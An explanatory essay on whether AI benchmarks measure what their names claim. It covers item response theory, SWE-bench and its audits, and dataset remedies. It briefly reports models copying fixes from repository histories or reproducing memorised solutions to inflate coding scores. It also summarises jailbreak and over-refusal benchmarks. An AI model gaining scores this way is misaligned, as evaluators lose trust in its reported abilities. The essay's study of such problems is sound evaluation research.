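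Benchmarks for safety concepts such as bias and refusal often correlated weakly with others of the same name. Psychologists call it a jingle fallacy to treat different things as the same because they share a name. Rankings on knowledge benchmarks correlated with those on reasoning benchmarks about as strongly as reasoning benchmarks did with one another. Treating related things as different because their names differ is a jangle fallacy. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* explains both terms.

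### Item response theory and BenchMIRT

Comparing whole benchmarks can't show whether the questions inside one of them test different things. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, works with individual questions. It starts from a table with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 for each right or wrong answer. In the simplest version, each model has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty b, and the chance of a right answer is

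P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The chance is 50% if the ability equals the difficulty and 73% if the ability is one unit higher. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best account for the whole table.

Some questions separate strong models from weak ones better than others, so a common extension gives each question a discrimination parameter a, changing the formula to σ(a(θ − b)). For a question of difficulty 0 and two models with abilities of 1 and −1, a discrimination of 3 gives the stronger model a 95% chance of answering correctly and the weaker one 5%. With a discrimination of 0.2, the chances are 55% and 45%, so the question is almost no help in identifying the stronger model.

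The multidimensional version gives each model several abilities and each question a separate discrimination for each:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d),

where d plays the part of the difficulty. Suppose a cautious but weak model has abilities (2, −1), a clever but careless one has (−1, 2), and d is 0. A question with discriminations (1.5, 0) depends only on the first ability, so the cautious model has a 95% chance of a right answer and the clever one 18%. A question with discriminations (0, 1.5) gives the opposite result. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds, each model scores about 57%, and the average hides the fact that they are opposites.

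*BenchMIRT* (2026), a method from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, applies this version to 100 language models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten come from a safety suite, but the program did not have these labels. It found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared when they repeated the analysis from scratch.

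WildJailbreak mixes safety and general reasoning. It contains harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much. Answers to the harmful requests were more closely related to the safety dimension, and answers to the harmless ones to general reasoning. Averaging over both kinds of request could therefore give two very different models the same score.

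HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, also had mixed results. Scores on ordinary requests, such as one for a phishing email, and on requests with extra context were related to safety, but scores on requests for copyrighted song lyrics were much less so. WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, was more strongly related to reasoning than to safety, and the relationship was negative. It counts failing to give the dangerous answer as the desired result, so models that reason better tend to get worse scores, and a model could look safe because it knows very little.

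BBQ again grouped with general reasoning. Desai and colleagues found the same with different models and a different method, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of either study. However, Ai2 names no other test of social bias among its benchmarks. A dimension appears in this kind of analysis when many questions share it, so a collection with few questions about bias was unlikely to produce a separate bias dimension, regardless of what BBQ measures.

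The two studies agree less on over-refusal. Ai2 found that WildJailbreak's harmless requests grouped with reasoning, while Desai and colleagues found that OR-Bench was far from reasoning. The studies used different requests and models, and an analysis with only two main dimensions has to describe over-refusal in terms of those two. Ai2 cautions that its findings don't necessarily mean the benchmarks are flawed, since a score can combine several signals and still be useful.

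### Safety tests after translation

Most safety tests are written in English and then translated, although the name "safety" does not limit them to one language. If a model gives more harmful answers to the translated version, either the model is less safe in that language or the translation has changed the test.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used item response theory to separate these causes. They worked with MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, and collected 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of models (a configuration is a model with particular settings, such as how much randomness it uses). Their formula for the chance of a safe answer is

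P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

Here θ is the model's general safety, δ adjusts it for the language, β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the overall difficulty of the language, and α is the prompt's discrimination. τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language that the other terms don't account for. A large τ suggests something unusual about that prompt in that language.

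Some of the largest values came from translation errors. One translation turned a request to hot-wire a car into a request to warm a car, and another turned drugging a drink into stealing one. A model that explains how to warm a car may then count as unsafe. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated prompts and found noticeable problems or worse in 11% of them. Still, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. The speakers judged that 12 of 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values involved a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution.

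Some of the errors were in the original prompts, not the translations. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to rate these prompts, and it classified 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, although MultiJail includes them all as harmful prompts. One prompt is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

Researchers had expected models to be less safe in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese. That was true of some model families, but 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. The 22 include all 16 configurations of Grok and all four of DeepSeek, so they are not independent cases. Zhang and colleagues don't know why English was worse. They checked whether Grok was giving safe answers in other languages because it hadn't understood the questions, but this explained very little.

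Bias tests are harder to translate, because stereotypes differ between countries. BBQ was designed only for the United States. KoBBQ, a Korean version, keeps some of BBQ's question templates, changes or removes others, and adds new ones about Korean society. According to *BanglaBBQ* (2026), the KoBBQ study found that a machine translation of BBQ measures bias differently from the adapted version.

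Translation can also undermine the use of item response theory to shorten English benchmarks. Researchers use the method to keep only the most informative questions, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) does for safety tests. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that difficulty carries over reliably from one language to another but discrimination does not, so questions that separate strong models from weak ones well in English may do so badly in translation. Even difficulty shifted significantly for a third to a half of the questions, after adjusting for how hard each language was overall.

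### Who names the shared factor?

Statistical methods can show that a set of questions tends to separate the same models, but a person has to decide what the questions have in common. The direction of a dimension is also arbitrary. In one of Ai2's runs, a lower number on the safety dimension meant a safer model, which the researchers could tell only by looking at the questions.

The choice of dimensions is partly arbitrary too. In the two-dimensional formula, anyone can replace the abilities θ₁ and θ₂ with their sum and difference, because

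a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂)(θ₁ + θ₂) + ½(a₁ − a₂)(θ₁ − θ₂).

If a statistical model predicts answers from two dimensions, safety and reasoning, those dimensions can be replaced with "safety plus reasoning" and "safety minus reasoning" without changing any predicted answer. The answers alone therefore can't show which pair is right. Analysts usually choose the pair that is easiest to interpret, which is sensible but relies on their judgement.

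A dimension called "general reasoning" may also reflect something much simpler, such as the size of the model. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that when researchers extract abilities from benchmark scores with methods designed for people, the main one often reflects model size. Larger models do better on almost everything, and nothing comparable affects human test takers. Kearns's proposed statistical model, which includes size explicitly, fitted the scores better than the standard method.

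The number of dimensions isn't settled either. Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusing harmful requests is mostly one ability, because a single factor dominated the answers to MultiJail. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench with a different set of models and found that one dimension was too few, but could not identify what the additional dimensions represented. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians developed the usual methods. An exam normally has many more candidates than questions, but BenchMIRT had 100 models and 34,000 questions. Many models are also closely related.

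Researchers can test whether a dataset's name fits by changing the questions. If weak reading explains many wrong answers on BBQ, rewriting its scenes in simpler sentences, with the same people and the same missing information, should raise weaker models' accuracy. If their scores don't change, "reading comprehension" is probably the wrong name.

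## SWE-bench: a dataset checked example by example and still narrow

"Software engineering" is a more definite name than "reasoning", because people can observe what engineers do and compare a dataset with it. SWE-bench ("SWE" is short for software engineering) is a good dataset for this comparison. AI companies used one version of it as their standard measure of coding for about two years. Professional developers had checked every problem in that version, and other researchers later counted what the problems contained.

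### How a bug report becomes a problem

Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, mostly on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature writes a short report called an issue. A programmer who deals with the issue submits a proposed code change called a pull request, ideally with tests, which are small programs that check how the code behaves. If the project's maintainers accept the change, they merge it.

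*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds problems from these records. A model receives the issue and the whole codebase as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of edits to the code) without seeing the tests. The patch passes only if the tests that failed before the original fix now succeed and the tests that already succeeded still do. In one problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, the issue reports that a function crashes on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test checks that the function now returns the right result. Any patch that passes the tests is accepted, so the tests stand in for L(x), the set of acceptable outputs.

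The builders started with 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept a problem only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They dropped problems whose code would not install. They also dropped those whose tests called a function that the fix had introduced, because the new function's name is rarely in the issue and even a person could not guess it. This left 2,294 problems, or 2.5% of the pull requests.

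The filters changed the mix of repositories. Django, a framework for building websites, supplied 18% of the initial pull requests, 25% of those left after the first filter, and 37% of the finished dataset. Matplotlib, a plotting library, supplied nearly as many initial pull requests as Django but only 8% of the finished problems. The projects probably differ in how consistently programmers add tests and link their changes to issues. If so, a repository's share of SWE-bench depends more on these habits than on how much engineering people do in it.

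### How 2,294 problems became 500

Automatic filters can't detect unclear issues or unfair tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers with Python experience reviewed a random 1,699 of the 2,294 problems. Three developers independently rated each problem from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a problem if any of the three gave a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another serious fault.

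In one bad problem, the issue reports that scikit-learn, a machine learning library, ignores a setting called "copy". The hidden test requires the patch to produce a deprecation warning with particular wording, which the project's programmers chose in a discussion that the model never sees.

The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other faults led to the removal of 68.3% of the problems, leaving about 539. OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take an engineer more than an hour, and picked the rest at random to make up the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

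Any one of the three reviewers could veto a problem. If each wrongly objected to 10% of the sound problems, independently of the others, together they would discard 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI concedes that the filter was probably overzealous, but accepted this to be more confident in the problems that remained.

The filter removed a much larger share of the long problems than of the short ones. The reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the 1,699 problems, or about 377, would take more than an hour. Verified contains 45 of these. Since OpenAI kept all the long problems it could, only about 12% of them seem to have passed the filter, compared with about 37% of the short ones. A likely reason is that longer problems involve more decisions, so the issue is more likely to omit something and the tests are more likely to depend on one programmer's choices.

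OpenAI reports that models also scored higher on Verified within each level of difficulty, which is good evidence that the review removed impossible problems and not just hard ones. But GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on Verified partly because Verified has a larger share of easy problems.

### What the 500 problems contain

The developers had verified the problems, but nobody had yet compared the whole set with software engineering. Brand and Denain (2025) did so in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

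| Facet | Make-up of SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Language | Python only |
| Repositories | 12, with nearly half of the problems from Django, over 80% from the five largest and about 8% from the five smallest |
| Kind of change | Bug fixes 87%, feature requests 9%, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) 4% |
| Time an experienced engineer would need | Under 15 minutes 39%; 15 minutes to an hour 52%; one to four hours 8%; more than four hours, three problems |
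| Date of the issue | Half from 2020 or earlier, some up to 12 years old |

OpenAI's reviewers estimated these times, and the estimates may be too low. The evaluator METR asked engineers to fix four of the "under 15 minutes" problems, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four problems are too few to correct the table, and Brand and Denain note that METR did not specify how well the engineers knew the code. The ranking does fit the size of the original fixes, which averaged 5 lines for the shortest group, 14 for the next and 50 for problems estimated at one to four hours.

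Software engineering has no agreed target distribution, so we can't calculate SWE-bench's total variation distance from it, but the direction of the skew is clear. Engineers also design systems, build features and work out what vague requests mean. Most work on private code that a model has never seen, and many never write Python.

Most of the profile follows from the filters. Brand and Denain explain that a merged pull request with its own tests is usually a small, isolated bug fix. The rule against tests that call new functions must have had a similar effect, since tests for a new feature normally call new functions. The reviewers then removed unclear requests that an engineer could have clarified by asking a colleague. Each filter had a good reason, but together they selected the part of engineering that comes with clear instructions and an automatic check.

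The problems are old for a different reason. The builders collected them from the projects' whole histories in 2023, and the dataset has not changed since, although they had presented easy updating as one of its advantages.

Some disagreements about SWE-bench come from different ideas of the task. Some issues suggest a fix, and Aleithan and colleagues called this a "solution leak" that makes the benchmark unrealistic. Brand and Denain reply that real bug reports often suggest fixes and that many projects ask for them. The suggestions belong in the dataset if the task is to resolve issues as users write them, but they are a shortcut if the task is to work out a fix unaided.

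### What a score on it means

Brand and Denain conclude that Verified mainly tests whether a model can navigate a Python codebase and fix small, well-defined problems. A near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories without help. The dataset is a much fairer sample of "Python bug fixing" than of "software engineering".

They still called SWE-bench one of the best public tests of coding agents. Earlier benchmarks mostly tested writing short programs from scratch, while in SWE-bench a model has to search a large codebase, use tools and solve a problem that a real user had. A high score would also be useful because engineers could hand over such work and spend their time on design and new features.

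A SWE-bench score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives it tools for searching and editing files. Brand and Denain report 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. In OpenAI's 2024 comparison on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% depending on the scaffold. Someone choosing a complete coding tool wants the score to include the scaffold's effect, but that effect is irrelevant variance when comparing models.

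### How well the checking held up

Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 problems were still faulty. They found 85 problems that none of the five best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 faulty. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be faulty, or 6% of the benchmark. If the rate were similar among problems that only one or two of the submissions had solved, the total would be 10%.

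OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault the engineers reported. The reviewers found that 82 of the problems (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person.

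| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| "Narrow" tests, which demand details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| "Wide" tests, which check behaviour that the issue never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The 82 problems are 16.4% of Verified, so at least that share of it is faulty if OpenAI's reviewers judged correctly. The 59.4% figure covers only problems that a strong model often failed, where faults are most likely. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied it to the whole benchmark, which would mean about 297 faulty problems.

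OpenAI uses "narrow test cases" to mean over-strict scoring tests that reject some correct patches. This is a different fault from a narrow dataset, which leaves out kinds of work, and a dataset could have one without the other. OpenAI's example comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. The original builders' rule against tests that call new functions should have excluded this problem, and the three reviewers should have caught it in 2024, but it passed both checks.

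The example of a "wide" test comes from a SymPy pull request that fixed three separate issues in the same function. The problem describes only the last of them, but the tests check all three.

Both audits looked for faults among problems that models failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict but will mostly miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass those. Brand and Denain cite research by Wang and colleagues showing that some patches pass SWE-bench's tests while breaking other parts of the program. The true share of faulty problems could therefore be well above 16%, and some of the extra faults could raise scores instead of lowering them.

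### Models that had seen the answers

OpenAI's second reason for abandoning Verified was contamination. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

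OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each of the 500 problems. GPT-5 had the correct patch and up to 15 turns to draw out what the model had memorized. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Because GPT-5 had the correct patch, its questions could have given away the answers, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this.

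This shows that leading models had trained on some of the problems and their solutions. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI doesn't say how many problems each model had memorized. The 31 "almost impossible" problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best published score had gained in the previous six months, when it rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. That comparison is only suggestive, but it explains why OpenAI stopped trusting small improvements. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and asked other developers to do the same.

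Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's makers, rejects the general argument that public data makes a benchmark invalid. Press (2026) points out that models scored around 0% on such benchmarks at first, which they would not have done if they had memorized the answers. The early evidence supports him. In 2023, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the problems from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones when given the files that needed editing. But a model that solves so few problems can't show much difference between the two periods, and a bigger model trained later may memorize answers that an earlier one did not. OpenAI's examples are direct evidence that this happened.

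Other coding benchmarks have the same problem. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. Models did 32% to 62.5% better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. Some of that gap may exist because common problems are also easy.

A model can also find the answer during the test if the history in its copy of the repository includes later changes, because the original fix is among them. Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off network access, according to its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though the page still gives the error rate as 5% to 10%.

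### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Deng, Da and colleagues introduced it in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) and designed it to avoid both contamination and easy problems. Its 1,865 problems consist of a public set of 731, a private set of 858 that the company Scale AI holds back to test for overfitting, and a set of 276 from the private code of startups. The public problems come from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on them. In OpenAI's test, contamination was rarer than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

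OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, after an audit of the 731 public problems. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 problems as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged problem by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged problem, and were meant to form their own judgement before reading the automatic analysis. The agents and researchers counted 200 broken problems (27.4% of the 731) and the engineers 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

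The audit sorted the faults into four kinds. "Overly strict tests" (formerly "narrow tests") and "underspecified prompts" (formerly "wide tests") lead to good patches failing. "Low-coverage tests" let incomplete patches pass, and a "misleading prompt" points the model towards the wrong behaviour. The engineers gave low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

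*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems. The most common fault was lenient tests, which barely checked what the issue asked for. One person's judgement of 100 problems is weaker evidence than five engineers' judgement of 286, but a random sample doesn't favour problems that models fail.

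Judging by the scores, models seem to pass many broken problems. The best result on the public set had reached 80.3%. If 27.4% of the problems are broken, a model that solved every sound one would get 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points must have come from broken problems. That is more than the 4.1% of the benchmark that the agents counted as mainly too lenient. By the engineers' numbers, at least 14.4 points came from broken problems, and 9.4% of the benchmark was mainly too lenient. Models therefore seem to have passed some problems whose tests required things the instructions didn't mention. They might have guessed these from the surrounding code, or remembered them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from projects'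 histories.

Scale AI has since released a new version, SWE-Bench Pro V2. Morph, a vendor that tracks coding scores, lists it as a "validated" public set of 642 problems, dated September 22, 2026. If V2 is the old public set with some problems removed, Scale AI removed 89, fewer than half of those that OpenAI's reviewers called broken. It would then have had to repair the others or disagree that they were broken. Outsiders can't easily check this because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI did not publish its judgements on individual problems in either 2026 audit. In 2024 it had released all its reviewers' ratings.

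OpenAI's two audits in 2026 tested whether the problems were correct and whether models had seen them. Neither counted how many languages, repositories or kinds of work the dataset covered. Even if OpenAI had repaired all 82 faulty problems in Verified and found an uncontaminated model to test, the dataset would still have been mostly short Python bug fixes, nearly half of them in Django.

### Do the successors cover more of the work?

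SWE-Bench Pro differs from Verified on most of the facets that Brand and Denain used:

| Facet | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Python | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go |
| Repositories | 12, nearly half of the problems from one | 41, with at most 100 problems from each |
| Kind of change | 87% bug fixes | Bug fixes and features, including security, speed and user interfaces |
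| Average size of the original fix | About 13 lines (leaving out the three longest problems) | 107 lines in 4.1 files |
| Time needed | About 90% under an hour | Hours to days for some problems, by its makers' estimate |
| Access to the code | Public | Public for most problems, private for 276 |

The limit of 100 problems per repository spreads the problems much more evenly across repositories. The effective number of repositories in the original SWE-bench, based on its 2,294 problems, is about 5. For Pro's public set it is at least 9.9 out of a possible 11, if each project supplies between 50 and 100 problems, as Deng and colleagues describe. They acknowledge that Java, C++ and Rust are still underrepresented.

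Pro also leaves out small fixes, which Verified includes. Engineers do make such fixes, so a benchmark without them represents only the larger changes in software engineering. Pro's builders excluded changes of up to 10 lines as trivial, and Deng and colleagues criticise Verified because 161 of its 500 problems need only one or two lines.

SWE-Bench Pro also handles unclear issues differently. Scale Labs' web page for the benchmark lists the removal of ambiguous issues from other benchmarks as one reason for building it. For Pro, people rewrote such issues and added a list of requirements, with the names of any functions that the tests expected. This keeps long problems in the dataset, but the instructions are far more detailed than most engineers receive. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject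 valid solutions. That must explain much of it, but a model without the requirements also has less information about what to build.

Models seem to do worse on private code. GPT-5 scored 15.7% on the startups' code. On Pro's public set, it scored 41.8% in one run and 25.9% in another that was limited to 50 steps and $2 per problem. The models tested on the startups' code are largely those from the limited run, so the same limits probably applied to both, which would make the gap about 10 points rather than 26. Some of that gap may come from contamination of the public code, and some from harder problems in the startups' code.

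Other successors each improve on SWE-bench in some respect. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 problems in nine languages. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes DeepSWE, which has 113 problems from 91 repositories in five languages. DeepSWE's builders wrote the problems and solutions themselves and did not merge the solutions into the public projects, so those projects' histories don't contain the answers.

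Broad coverage is much easier to get without human review. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists SWE-Bench++, an automatically built set that is far broader than Verified, with 11,133 problems from 3,971 repositories in 11 languages. But when developers reviewed problems from the original SWE-bench, which was also built automatically, they rejected two thirds of them. Unless the newer methods are much better, a large share of the problems in SWE-Bench++ may be unfair too.

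Companies rarely allow their private code to be used in benchmarks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from companies' own codebases, such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best system succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. Ten tasks are too few to cover much of what engineers do.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, says it added repositories and kinds of work to *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) to match the real distribution of coding more closely. SWE-2 fell from third of six models on version 1.1, with 50.0%, to last on version 2.0, with 23.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first. Cognition also made the grading stricter and the tasks larger, so the change in order can't be attributed to the broader coverage alone.

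## What to do with a dataset narrower than its name

A team that finds its dataset is narrower than its name, as SWE-bench is narrower than "software engineering", can change the claim, the way it reports scores, or the data. The choice depends mainly on whether people still need the broad claim and whether the dataset has any examples of the kinds of task it underrepresents.

| Remedy | When it fits | Cost | How it can fail |
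|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the dataset or narrow the claim | The examples are sound and the narrower claim is still useful | Very little work, but a modest name may attract less attention | People who cite the score leave out the qualification |
| Report scores by facet | Every kind that matters has enough examples for its own score | Labelling the examples, and a table in place of one number | Small groups give noisy scores, and readers average them again |
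| Reweight | The team knows the target shares and has some examples of every kind | A wider margin of error | It can't fill an empty category |
| Add examples | The team can find a fair sample of the missing kinds | New collection and checking, and old scores no longer compare with new ones | The new examples bring a skew of their own |
| Build a second dataset | The missing part is large, or needs different instructions | About as much as the first dataset | People keep using the first one |
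| Retire the dataset | Many answers are wrong, models have memorised them, or the data harms people | The record of past scores ends | Copies stay in use |

Narrowing the claim takes effect immediately, so it makes sense to do it first even if the team plans to collect more data. Reporting scores by facet is the next easiest remedy, but it takes more examples than people tend to expect. If a model describes 16 of 20 night scenes acceptably, the 95% interval for its 80% score runs from about 58% to 92%.

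Narrowness alone is rarely a good reason to retire a dataset, because giving it an accurate name solves the same problem with much less effort. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, its reasons were faulty problems and contamination. Retirement is also hard to enforce. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) examined 14 image datasets of people, 11 of which were no longer officially available. One of these was MS-Celeb-1M, a huge collection of faces that included private people who had never agreed to be in it. People were still downloading it from a file-sharing site, and other researchers had published datasets derived from it.

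### A face dataset whose makers narrowed its scope

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) contains 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, collected from the web. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts released it in 2007 to study face recognition in uncontrolled conditions and presented it as covering the conditions of everyday life. Its best-known test is face verification, in which a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. In 2014 and 2015 the researchers added scores from several companies, including Baidu, to the results page.

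In about 2019 or 2020, the *Labeled Faces in the Wild* team narrowed the dataset's stated scope by adding a disclaimer to its home page. They warned that verification scores are a poor guide to the harder problem of finding one person among many. They also noted that the dataset has no babies, very few children or people over 80, a fairly small proportion of women, and few or no people of many ethnicities, and that poor lighting, extreme poses and low resolution are uncommon in it. They said they published it to help research, "not to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment".

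The disclaimer also rules out some of the other remedies. The makers write that LFW has too little data for strong statistical conclusions about subgroups, so reporting by facet would not work, and no weighting can produce a score for babies. The gaps in pose may be partly due to the makers keeping only faces found by an automatic detector, which works best on upright faces seen from the front.

The description changed, but the photographs, the test pairs and the name, which still includes "in the wild", stayed the same. The makers have also left known errors in the test, including seven pairs that show two different people but are labelled as the same person, because earlier systems were scored with those errors in place.

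LFW's disclaimer came more than ten years after the dataset, when other datasets had already been built from it. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* counts at least 20 datasets that incorporate LFW. One of them, Fine-grained LFW, replaced the pairs of randomly chosen strangers with 3,000 pairs of strangers who look alike, which is closer to what an impostor would try. It still has no babies, though, because it uses the same photographs. *An Ethical Highlighter* concludes that disclaimers are important but "not enforceable alone", and suggests that makers of sensitive datasets review each request for access.

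### Extending a dataset

One option is to collect broader data, as Williams, Nangia and Bowman did with MNLI because they thought SNLI, an inference dataset that takes its sentences from image captions, was too narrow. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) explains that captions describe visible scenes, so words about time, belief or obligation, such as "yesterday", "know" and "should", hardly occur in SNLI. MNLI has 433,000 sentence pairs from ten kinds of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. Five of the ten appear only in the development and test sets, to test how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of text.

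Workers wrote the new pairs, and four more people labelled each of the 40,000 pairs in the development and test sets, adding 160,000 judgements. The resulting dataset was harder than SNLI, and its labels were about as reliable. ESIM, a network then among the best on SNLI, scored 86.7% when trained and tested on SNLI, and 72.2% when trained and tested on MNLI. Each kind of text has 2,000 test pairs, enough to score it separately with a margin of error of about 2 points. ESIM got 67.9% on magazine articles and 74.8% on government documents.

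Training on the broader dataset, MNLI, did not substitute for training on the narrower one, SNLI. ESIM trained on MNLI scored 60.7% on SNLI, 26 points below ESIM trained on SNLI's captions. Williams and colleagues left SNLI out of MNLI, but note that researchers can add it as an extra genre. When Williams and colleagues trained ESIM on both datasets, it scored 79.7% on SNLI and about the same on MNLI as when trained on MNLI alone.

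MNLI is also skewed. Its makers took roughly equal amounts of text from each source, which was reasonable, but nobody had measured how often people encounter each kind of text. They also left out texts that would be too difficult for untrained workers. The telephone calls date from 1990 and 1991, and none of the ten sources is social media. Crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each pair in much the same way as for SNLI, so the old shortcuts partly survived, as partial-input baselines later showed.

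Builders can cause a different skew by adding only hard examples. In adversarial filtering, they gather candidates and keep the ones that an existing model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that this can remove every example of a skill the task requires because that model already has the skill. A new model can then lead the ranking by making different mistakes instead of fewer, since the examples that would reveal its mistakes are gone. If the giraffe team filled its kitchen category this way, it would get only the kitchens that one model got wrong.

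### Why broad names persist

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025) reviews about 110 studies that criticise benchmarks. Several of the problems it describes help explain why a dataset keeps a name that is too broad. Companies use benchmark scores to attract customers and investors, and a broad claim presumably does this better than a narrow one. Researchers are expected to report results on the dominant benchmarks, even when a more specific one would suit their work better. There is also little reward for disclosing a benchmark's weaknesses.

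When a developer introduces a benchmark alongside a model that becomes popular, other researchers cite both, and the benchmark can become a standard without anyone intending it. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that more than 70% of the datasets in prominent computer vision papers had been reused from other domains. Each reuse can take a dataset further from its makers' description of it. Established benchmarks are also hard to replace. In a study of 3,765 benchmarks, only a small minority came into wide use. MMLU remains in use despite the errors that auditors have found.

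Eriksson and colleagues followed citations from the paper by Raji and colleagues and left out papers that mainly introduce or apply a benchmark. Their review is therefore a good catalogue of complaints and explanations, but it can't show how many benchmarks have misleading names or which cause matters most.

Readers also drop qualifications that the makers state clearly. According to *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety benchmarks, people often choose tests by reputation, metric names and headline numbers, and rarely read the full methods. The evaluator METR has had this problem with its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people take. In METR's (2026) list of common misreadings, one of the measure's main authors explains that it isn't how long an AI can work alone. The original tasks were mostly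 software and research, and the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on vision.

Authors often leave out even a one-word qualification. Under the "Bender rule" in language research, authors should name the language they study. *Do we Name the Languages we Study?* (2022) labelled nearly 1,000 articles from two conferences by hand and used classifiers for the rest. About 80% to 90% of articles at LREC, a conference on language resources, followed the rule, compared with 60% to 70% at ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics. Adding one word takes almost no effort, so effort can't be the only obstacle to accurate names.

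### In defence of narrow datasets

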